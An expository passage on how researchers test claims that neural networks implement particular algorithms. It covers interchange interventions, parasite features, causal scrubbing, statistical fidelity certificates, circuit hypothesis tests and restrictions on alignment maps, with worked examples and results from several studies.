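This linear map is invertible, since g = z1 and n = z2 + 1.5·z1. For the man, z1 = −1 and z2 = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If we replace z1 with the woman's value, 1, and leave z2 alone, n changes from −1 to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model now continues with "are". A researcher who looked only at this result would think that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, even though g affects nothing.

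The table compares all four kinds of pair with an algorithm that requires a singular verb for masculine subjects and a plural verb for feminine ones.

| Base | Source | n after the swap | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | −1 | is | is |
| Man | Woman | 2 | are | are |
| Woman | Man | −4 | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | −1 | is | are |

The swap fails in the last row, where both sentences are about women. z1 is the same in both, so the swap does nothing and the verb stays singular. No linear map that reads g can change this, because there is no difference to read. A test in which the four kinds of pair are equally common would give an IIA of 75%, and one that used only pairs of different gender would give 100%. An even simpler test is to run the model on a sentence about a woman without any swap. The algorithm predicts "are" but the model outputs "is", which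 refutes the claim that the model implements this algorithm.

### When a linear map can join two directions

Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist under fairly general conditions. A linear map, unlike a rotation, can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

new state = base state + ⟨r, source state − base state⟩ · w

The only constraint is that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. If the two directions are perpendicular, the proof takes the discriminative direction as r, and adds λ times the steering direction to it to get w. In the example λ is 1.5. The factor λ has to be large enough for a swap between classes to change the answer from any starting point, and small enough for a swap within a class to leave it alone:

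(shift that always changes the answer) / (gap between the classes) < λ < (shift that never changes it) / (spread within a class)

A suitable λ exists if each class is tightly bunched and the two classes are far apart. The condition does not require the network to use the first direction when it controls the second.

A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify, because it reads and writes along the same direction. With g = −1 and g = 1, a direction halfway between g and n would move n from −1 only to 0, which is not enough. But if the extra unit took the values −3 and 3, the same rotation would move n from −1 to 2, as before. Limiting φ to rotations makes parasite features rarer but doesn't rule them out.

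For pairs from the same class, the proof shows that the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged. This agrees with the algorithm only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer without the swap. It did not for sentences about women, so concluding that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network requires the extra assumption that their answers match when nothing is swapped.

### Gender, sentiment and a carried one

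To find parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map of two of the new coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They first trained it on the gender-to-verb task in Pythia 1B, with 400 pairs for training and 50 for testing. They measured how much a swap raises the odds of the intended verb form relative to the other. The swaps had strong effects in many layers, more than with rotations alone. For pairs of the same gender, they trained φ to change nothing, so the experiment tested whether gender can be made to steer the verb, not whether the model follows the algorithm in all four rows.

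Results were less consistent in other models. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer raised the odds about 17-fold with the more flexible map and 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did as well as the more flexible map, with both raising the odds about 12-fold.

That example is harmless because a researcher would hardly propose that gender controls the number of a verb. Sutter and colleagues' other main case involves a more plausible algorithm. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might keep a yes-or-no variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we replace the first sum's carry value with the second's, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this test with high accuracy on new sums.

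Same-class pairs, in which both sums need a carry or neither does, can't expose the problem here. The model gets 99.1% of the sums right by itself, so for these pairs its unchanged answer is almost always the one the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues offer three other reasons to doubt the result. First, they could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 10, and it worked at least 96.6% of the time for each number. Since nobody thinks that Llama adds 7 when it carries a one, the success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds.

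They also removed the two coordinates from the model, which lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. So the model's accuracy hardly depends on the coordinates that supposedly encode when to carry. This isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the drop is slightly larger than expected from removing random coordinates.

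The third piece of evidence comes from moving hidden states to many points in the plane of the two coordinates. The sums with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal, so moving a state from one cluster to the other did not change the answer. Similarly, in the gender example, if we give the man both of the woman's coordinates, z1 = 1 and z2 = −2.5, then n = −2.5 + 1.5 = −1, and the verb stays singular. The verb changes only if we swap one coordinate and leave the other as it was. In a control experiment on ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as they should if the model uses the variable.

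Testing on new words exposed the map for the untrained Pythia model, but it doesn't reliably expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues had Llama judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." They trained φ to steer the judgment by whether the subject was entertainment or food. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test had occurred in the training, yet swaps between the two topics still made the intended judgment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Llama presumably has a direction that distinguishes food from entertainment for any noun, so φ can use it with words that weren't in its training.

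The definition's weak point is the phrase "causally unrelated", which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge they use informally. They suggest two signs of independence: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first, but carrying a one and adding 10 do not. The conclusion about Llama therefore depends on the three observations above, and the model may still represent a carry elsewhere, perhaps in a form that no linear map can find.

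### Belief states

Some researchers compare networks with a probabilistic high-level model and fit the mapping in a simpler way. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, A or B, without showing which. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss the person has a 10% chance of switching coins. An observer who sees only the results can track the probability that the current coin is A, which is the observer's belief state.

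If the belief starts at 0.5 and the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.8. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to 0.26 and the chance of heads is 0.356.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden processes of this sort. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one of their processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct beliefs, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

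How much this finding shows depends on the process. With the two coins, the chance of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief, so any network that predicts well must contain enough information to work out the belief. The finding is more informative if different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues also studied a process like that, and found the distinctions between such beliefs when they combined the activations of several layers.

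Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. A transformer processes all the earlier symbols at once, so it doesn't have to update a belief one symbol at a time as the observer does. They derived how its attention layers could carry out an approximate update in parallel, and compared the predicted attention patterns and geometry with those of trained networks. The derivation makes the claim more specific than a good linear fit does, because it describes how the network arrives at the belief.

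A linear fit is a probe, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the belief. An interchange intervention could test that, even though the high-level model is probabilistic, because the belief is a fixed function of the symbols seen so far. In the coin example, one would run the network on heads, replace the part of its state that represents the belief with the corresponding part from a run on tails, and check whether the predicted chance of heads falls from 0.644 to 0.356. The test should compare the probabilities themselves. The usual IIA depends only on the most probable answer, so a network that predicted tails with a probability of 0.99 would pass as easily as one with the correct 0.644.

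The fit supplies directions for reading the belief, but it doesn't determine how to carry out that swap, because many different changes to the activations would move the reading from 0.74 to 0.26. Some might leave the prediction unchanged, and others might change it through a direction unrelated to the belief. If the researcher trains the write direction until the prediction comes out right, the result could be another parasite feature. It is safer to fix the write direction before looking at the predictions, for example as the average difference between the network's states after heads and after tails.

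## Statistical tests that could refute an implementation claim

Suppose a researcher has trained a mapping and reports that the network and the high-level model agreed on 194 of 200 sampled swaps, an IIA of 97%. This result can't refute an implementation claim unless the researcher has decided what score would be too low. A testable claim would be that, with this mapping and this way of sampling input pairs, the two models agree at least 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 93.6% to 98.9%, so the result neither establishes nor refutes that claim. If the models had agreed on only 170 swaps, the interval would have run from about 79% to 90%, and the claim would have failed.

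### Causal scrubbing

A method that an AI safety laboratory published in 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, derives the test from the hypothesis. The researcher draws the network and the hypothesis as two graphs of computing steps, and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each step of the hypothesis. The method then runs the network on an input but replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows:

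- If a part of the network corresponds to a step, its activations come from a random input that gives the step the same value.
- If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, its activations come from any random input.

The method works backwards from the output and applies these rules at every stage, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The researcher compares the average loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are) over these runs with the network's normal average loss, and the two should be the same if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research prefers real activations from other inputs to zeros or averages because zeros and averages can put the network into states it never normally enters.

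We can try this on the example network that compares two pairs. On the input (0,0,0,1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. If the hypothesis is the original circuit, h1 and h2 may come from any input whose first pair matches, such as (1,1,0,0), and h3 and h4 from any input whose second pair differs, such as (0,1,1,0). This gives a = 0 and b = 1, so the network still answers "different". Every other permitted choice also preserves the answer, and accuracy stays at 100%.

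The regrouped circuit does much worse. If we match D1 to h1 and h2, and D2 to h3 and h4, then on the input (0,0,0,0) we may take the values of the first two units from (0,1,0,0), because the first and third objects are equal there too. This makes a = 1, so if h3 and h4 keep their values, the answer changes from "same" to "different". Over all permitted choices, a and b are each 0 half the time, whatever the input, so accuracy falls to 50%.

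Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They report the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%, and their combination recovered 72%. They also examined how a two-layer language model continues a repeated phrase. The usual explanation recovered only 35%, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%.

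There is no threshold that these percentages must reach for a hypothesis to pass. Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency: the method allows only replacements that match exactly, yet they accept hypotheses that lose some performance. One of the method's developers later wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret the numbers but were "pretty confused about this".

### How errors cancel in an average

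A false hypothesis can recover 100% of the performance. Let the input consist of three independent coin flips, u, v and e, each +1 or −1, and let the right answer be u + v. The network has two units and adds them:

P = u + e, Q = v + e, output = P + Q = u + v + 2e

The output is always off by 2, so the average squared error is 4. Now take the false hypothesis that P represents u and that Q is irrelevant. Scrubbing takes P from an input with the same u, which gives u + e′, and takes Q from any input, which gives v″ + e″. The error is now

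e′ + e″ + v″ − v

These are four independent terms of size 1, so the average squared error is again 4. Losing v added 2 to the average, and separating the two copies of e subtracted 2.

Redwood Research describe this effect of correlated terms, and a similar one in which a hypothesis omits a component that normally holds the network back. To fix this, they suggest letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. Here the adversary could add that both units contain the same e. The error would then be 2e′ + v″ − v, which has a mean square of 6, so the hypothesis would fail.

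Comparing outputs one swap at a time also reveals the mistake. If we run the network with all three flips at +1 and copy Q from an input where v and e are −1, the output falls from 4 to 0, although Q is supposed to be irrelevant. IIA counts each disagreement separately, so one error can't offset another.

### What scrubbing and IIA can each reject

Causal scrubbing only changes activations in ways that shouldn't affect the output under the hypothesis, so it can't reject a hypothesis that allows no such changes. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first pair's hidden units record all four objects, that the second pair's units do too, and that the first record determines the output if the two conflict. Scrubbing can then replace activations only with those from an identical input, which changes nothing, so the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention refutes it by copying h1 and h2 from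 (0,0,0,0) into a run on (0,0,0,1). Under the hypothesis, the output should become "same", but both units are 0 on both inputs, so the network still outputs "different".

Scrubbing is better at detecting when a hypothesis leaves something out. Suppose the hypothesis correctly matches B1 to h1 and h2, but matches B2 only to h3 and ignores h4. Swaps of B1 never touch h3 or h4, so the IIA for B1 is 100%. Scrubbing fills h4 with values from random inputs, and accuracy drops to about 69%. To find the error with IIA, a researcher would have to swap B2 as well.

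Neither method can separate two features that always occur together in the test inputs, such as the size and color of the digits in the earlier experiments.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee proposed in July 2026, makes the claim precise enough to estimate with a known margin of error. The researcher specifies an input distribution D, a distribution Π over interventions, and a score Z between 0 and 1 for how much the two models' outputs disagree. The fidelity is

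F = 1 − (the average of Z over inputs from D and interventions from Π)

If Z is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, F is the IIA under D and Π. The formula shows that a model's fidelity is defined only for a particular choice of D, Π and Z. Because F is an average, it can be high even when a rare intervention always fails.

For a fixed number of runs n, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample average is wrong by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

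n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.02 on either side requires n = 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 runs. Halving the margin to 0.01 requires four times as many.

This calculation holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people look at the results after 100 runs, then after 500, and stop when the score looks good. Each look is another chance to get a good score by luck, so the true error rate can rise well above 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%, so the researcher may stop at any time, for any reason.

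Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% among all possible looks. The interval after run n is allowed an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), which is about 3% for the first run and 0.8% for the second, and these allowances sum to exactly 5% over all n. This makes the interval wider, so a margin of 0.02 takes about 31,000 runs.

In a more efficient version, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a fidelity of, say, 90%. If the true fidelity is 90%, the bets are fair on average and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so we can reject 90% if the money reaches 20. When every run agrees, the largest bet Asiaee allows multiplies the money by 1.05 per run, which takes it past 20 after 62 runs. In the experiments, an unreduced copy of a network took 64 runs to pass this threshold, compared with 889 for the simple sequence.

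### How the choice of swaps changes the verdict

Asiaee first tested a network that recognizes MNIST digits. The high-level models were smaller versions of the same network that kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test swapped each retained unit's value, with probability p, for that unit's value on another image. The table shows the estimated fidelity of three versions with 256 units.

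| How the smaller network was made | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units with fitted linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At p = 0.1, all three have a fidelity of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and 64 runs are enough to establish this for the best one. At p = 0.5, all three fall far short. Because a random half of the units passes the test at p = 0.1, passing it is weak evidence that someone has found the units that matter.

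How disagreement is scored also matters when the swaps are severe. At p = 0.5, one reduced network had a fidelity of 67% when only the predicted digits were compared, but 58% when the predicted probabilities were compared. At p = 0.2 or below, the difference between the two measures was too small to detect.

Researchers may want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if each result is weighted to correct for how often the researcher chose that kind of swap, so that the estimate still refers to Π. For example, a swap chosen twice as often as Π specifies counts half as much. But targeted sampling saved few runs in the experiments, and targeting based on earlier failures took more runs than ordinary random sampling. It took a median of 118 runs rather than 88 to show that a poor model's fidelity was below 70%, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to confirm that a good model's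 was at least 90%.

The second set of experiments used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) responsible for the answer. Asiaee ran the model on an altered sentence, restored some heads to their values on the original sentence, and measured how much of the preference for "Mary" returned:

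recovery = (score after restoring − score on altered sentence) / (score on original − score on altered sentence)

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1, so the average doesn't show overshooting. Restoring 13 heads gave an average recovery of 97.2%, and 357 runs established that it was above 95%. Restoring only three heads gave 96.4%, and 840 runs established that this was also above 95%. Sets of 7, 9 and 11 heads passed too. The certificates are all valid, but they don't identify which heads make up the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't determine whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

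### Hypothesis tests for subnetworks

A standard hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that it keeps unless the data contradict it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed such tests for the claim that a small subnetwork performs a task. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the subnetwork and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other on a random input, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
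- Independence: after someone disables the subnetwork, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: every connection should matter. The researchers add a random path to the subnetwork, remove one of its connections and record the effect. A real connection should matter more than these presumably useless ones.

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applies the tests to two hand-written subnetworks and four found in trained models. Three of those found in trained models are the induction subnetwork, which continues repeated phrases, the docstring subnetwork, which predicts variable names in a program's documentation, and the greater-than subnetwork, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

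| Subnetwork | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written ones | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object ("Mary") | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. For equivalence and independence, the null hypothesis is that the subnetwork has the desired property, so a subnetwork can pass because there is too little data. For example, if a subnetwork does better than the full model on 80% of inputs, the two are far from equivalent, but an exact test on ten inputs would miss this 62% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences. With Asiaee's certificates, by contrast, too little data leaves a claim uncertified.

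A subnetwork that does much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half also passes the equivalence test, because the differences cancel.

Two other tests are more lenient and compare the candidate with 100 random subnetworks. The candidate must beat at least 96 of them to establish, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than 90% of all random subnetworks of that kind. The indirect-object and greater-than subnetworks beat random ones that contained 90% of the full model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Yet removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object subnetwork and 50% from the greater-than subnetwork had little effect on faithfulness.

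The other lenient test checks whether disabling the candidate does more damage than disabling a random subnetwork. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, disabling the whole model oddly did less damage than disabling the candidate. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, but not when they used zeros. Asiaee cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which also found that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers disable components, and a 2025 analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, which found problems with variance and reliability in such evaluations.

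The "Mary" heads recovered 97% of the model's preference in Asiaee's experiments, while a subnetwork for the same task fails all three strict tests here. These results are compatible because a set of heads can be enough to restore an answer even if the subnetwork contains unnecessary connections and the rest of the model retains some information about the task.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

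IIA and causal scrubbing compare only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that an explanation should also get the intermediate steps right. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of stages. For each stage, one function translates activations into the explanation's terms and another translates back. Their four main axioms set a maximum error rate ε for four comparisons:

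- Prefix equivalence: run both from the input to a given stage, and compare the translated states.
- Component equivalence: give one stage of the explanation the network's actual state from the stage before, and compare the results.
- Prefix replaceability: run the explanation up to a given stage, translate back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the normal one.
- Component replaceability: do the same, but replace only one stage of the network.

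Checking each stage separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 50% of them.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x1", and up to five variables. In their explanation, the first block reads the clauses, hidden units in the second block check whether particular assignments of true and false satisfy them all, and the last step outputs "yes" if any of these units is active. The reading stage matched their explanation on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas, which gives an upper limit on ε of 0.004%.

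They tried two accounts of the hidden units. A simple one lists the assignments that activate each unit, and a more complex one uses decision trees. The upper limits on the error rates were:

| Account of the hidden units | Wrong about which units are active | Changes the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who looked only at answers would prefer the simple lists, even though they are much worse at predicting what happens inside the network. This is good evidence that output tests can favor the wrong explanation.

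A weakness of comparing internal states is that the result can depend on how the tester defines equality between them. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. When they treated states as equal if they had the same later effects, the second stage matched perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, it never matched. They regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. None of the four comparisons combines information from two inputs, so they can miss errors that an interchange intervention would find.

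Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical reason for checking intermediate steps. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the model itself, refers to real entities in it, describes a continuous causal chain and is falsifiable. Such an explanation should have "explanatory faithfulness", meaning that its intermediate states closely match the network's at each layer, whereas "behavioural faithfulness" requires only the same outputs. A claim of explanatory faithfulness can therefore be refuted by a mismatch at any layer, even when the outputs agree.

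Matching a network's hidden states doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Alice and Bob read the same small XOR network as two different circuits, and each circuit can match every hidden state after a linear change of coordinates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right precision depends on what the explanation is for. A safety guarantee may need a closer match than a rough way of steering the model. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't determine the tolerance from the network alone.

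### Covering fewer inputs for a better match

If a high-level model fails on some inputs, the researcher can restrict the claim to the others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* measures the resulting trade-off between the claim's accuracy and the share of inputs it covers. It assigns different inputs to different high-level models, and the remainder to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

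GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, might sometimes add the first two numbers before the third and sometimes keep all three separate. In the middle layers, no single model with a definite order of steps fitted perfectly. The trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum, scored 100% in every layer.

The method computes the result of swapping each variable between every pair of inputs. It then assigns each high-level model as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA among those inputs above a threshold. In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions. When the required IIA was 100%, single models covered at most about half of the expressions, while two combinations of models covered 75% and 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every model covered all of them.

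This is more honest than reporting an average of 80% without saying where the failures are. But the method groups the inputs using the same swaps it then scores, which biases the score upward, and it scores only swaps within a group. A stricter test would define the groups by a rule, such as "the first number is at most 3", and run new swaps, including some between groups.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

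A causal claim also depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result supports that claim over other explanations. For example, when a researcher restores activations and the answer returns, the result supports the claim only if the change did not act through a normally inactive pathway.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers in May 2026 to see whether they state such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score on a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part.

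Only one person coded the ten papers. The researchers had selected them deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. In an extension to 30 papers, two coders also found no section on assumptions, but they worked from abstracts, which wouldn't normally include one. They often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions.

Lin and Liu propose that papers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. That seems reasonable, even if the audit is too small to show how many papers need it.

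### What must be fixed before testing

Any implementation claim has to specify a model, mapping, inputs, interventions and tolerance. A statistical test also needs a probability for each intervention, a score, and either a set number of runs or a stopping rule that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly. The researcher should write all of these down in advance, because otherwise they could rescue the claim after a bad result by changing one of them. A trained mapping therefore has to stay fixed once the test on new inputs begins.

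Testing 64 high-level models and reporting the best raises the chance that at least one looks good by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 64. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, a margin of 0.02 then requires about 9,800 runs per model, compared with about 4,600 when only one model is tested.

Testing one model gives no evidence against an untested model, no matter how many runs the test includes. If Alice's circuit agrees with the network on all of 4,600 random swaps, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such swaps. If Bob's circuit also agrees on 4,600 random swaps in his own coordinates, he can conclude the same about his. More runs with the same result would lower both limits without favoring either circuit. Interventional separation selection is used to find interventions on which models disagree, but it compares only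 the models on its list of candidates.

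## Restrictions meant to keep a claim meaningful when several models fit

More swaps can't decide between Alice's and Bob's readings of the XOR network, so researchers need another way to keep such claims meaningful. Most proposed remedies restrict the mapping, while others either add conditions the claim must meet or weaken the claim.

### Linear maps only

The simplest proposal is to require a linear alignment map φ. This rules out both the lookup table in the vacuity theorem and the relabelling that turned the rival circuit M* into the original one. The argument for it is that each layer starts with weighted sums of activations, so it can read a variable that lies along a direction in one step, whereas a nonlinear code takes more computation to decode. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to read causal variables out of networks, on tasks including arithmetic, sentiment,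 factual recall and syntax. But those studies assumed linear codes, so they can't show how often networks use other ones.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences and found "onion" representations, in which each symbol has its own direction and the size of the activation along it encodes the symbol's position. Suppose an A in first position adds 1 along A's direction and an A in second position adds 0.1. The possible values are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. To swap only the first position, a researcher has to replace the 1 and leave the 0.1 alone. No linear map can do that because one coordinate holds both, but a non-linear map that separates the digits can.

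Another apparent exception to linear coding came from a model trained on games of Othello. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model had a non-linear representation of which squares were black or white. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code for a slightly different variable, whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. A piece's color is the XOR of that variable and whose turn it is, and XOR isn't linear. So a poor choice of high-level variable can make a linear code look non-linear.

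Some variables lie along curves. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes an image encoder whose activations trace a string-like shape as a car changes position. The researchers fitted a curve to this shape and moved the encoder's internal state along it to test whether the car in the predicted image would move too. A linear map can still capture such a variable. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, replacing both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's produces Thursday exactly. Problems arise if the researcher gives the variable only one coordinate, or moves in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday and stops inside the circle, where no day lies.

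This ambiguity may explain why experts describe the evidence differently. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, though they note that some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite some of the same work as strong evidence that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly.

Even where linearity holds, it doesn't make an explanation unique. Alice and Bob both use linear coordinates, and so do parasite features, which join two unrelated directions. The restriction also makes failures harder to interpret, since a search may find nothing only because the code isn't linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is some reason to expect a linear code for the variable.

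### Charging for complexity

A less rigid approach is to allow any map but penalize complex ones. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, because a complex probe can memorize the answers. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which they gave each word a random label, trained the probe to predict those labels as well, and compared its accuracy on the two tasks. High accuracy on both mainly shows that the probe can memorize. In 2020, Voita and Titov used description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe.

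According to Sutter and colleagues, the probing literature never settled how much accuracy should justify how much complexity, and the same problem returns with φ. Description length seems to offer an exchange rate, because it measures both in bits:

total cost = bits to describe φ + bits to correct its errors

But the result depends on the size of the test. Suppose a simple map takes 1,000 bits to describe and gets 90% of swaps right, while a flexible one takes 10,000 bits and gets 99% right. If the answers are yes or no, correcting the errors takes about 0.47 bits per swap for the simple map and 0.08 for the flexible one. After about 23,200 swaps, the flexible map's smaller corrections offset its extra 9,000 bits. So the simple map needs fewer bits in total for a test with 20,000 swaps, and the flexible one needs fewer for a test with 30,000, even though the network is the same.

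How complex a map is also depends on the language used to describe it. The lookup table is enormous if we list every entry, but a short program could generate it by working out the input from the hidden state, running the regrouped circuit, and picking a hidden state that leads to the circuit's answer. In a language that lets the program call the network and the circuit, one of the least informative maps is also one of the simplest. Counting adjustable parameters avoids this problem, but that too is a choice about which maps should count as simple.

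A low total score doesn't show that the network uses the variable. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) points out that a compact code can predict a network's later behavior even if the network never reads the code's coordinates. The paper therefore tests separately whether a compact state is sufficient, whether it allows selective control, and whether effects pass through it in the unmodified network.

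Control tasks test whether a method would also succeed with meaningless labels. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) used such a control on linear maps in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers looked for coordinates that carry the effect of a source's authority on the model's answers about the colors of things. They fitted one to four coordinates on 36 things and tested them on 24 others. Extra coordinates carried more of the effect on the new things, but they failed the controls for specificity, which included coordinates fitted to shuffled authority labels. Without those controls, the improvement would have looked like good evidence that the extra coordinates encode authority.

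The argument for preferring simple algorithms is better than the one for preferring simple maps. Geiger and colleagues note that people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, so a compact, general algorithm is a reasonable guess about what training has produced. But this doesn't help us choose between Alice's and Bob's circuits, which are about equally compact.

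### Predicting behavior on new inputs

A researcher can also demand that an explanation work beyond the inputs used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables found on familiar inputs help predict when a language model will be wrong on unfamiliar ones. They mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and located its variables with distributed alignment search, using linear maps. They then changed the inputs in ten ways that kept the correct method for solving the task the same. For example, giving prices in lira instead of dollars lowered the language model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

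Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. In the task whose answer is "Mary", one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers copy the coordinates for this variable from a run on a new sentence into runs on several familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the model then picks the name in the position that is correct for the new sentence, the variable is working as the algorithm requires, and the researchers predict that the model will get the new sentence right.

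They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on right and wrong answers. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of several confidence measures.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
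|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two bounds? Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing "Mary"; names in a different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts; different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice; distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. The advantage appeared mainly when the inputs changed. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. On rephrased versions of the "Mary" task, the probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

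Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA tended to be better predictors, but once the IIA was close to 100%, further increases brought no improvement. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. They therefore suggest using prediction as a tiebreaker between locations with similar IIAs.

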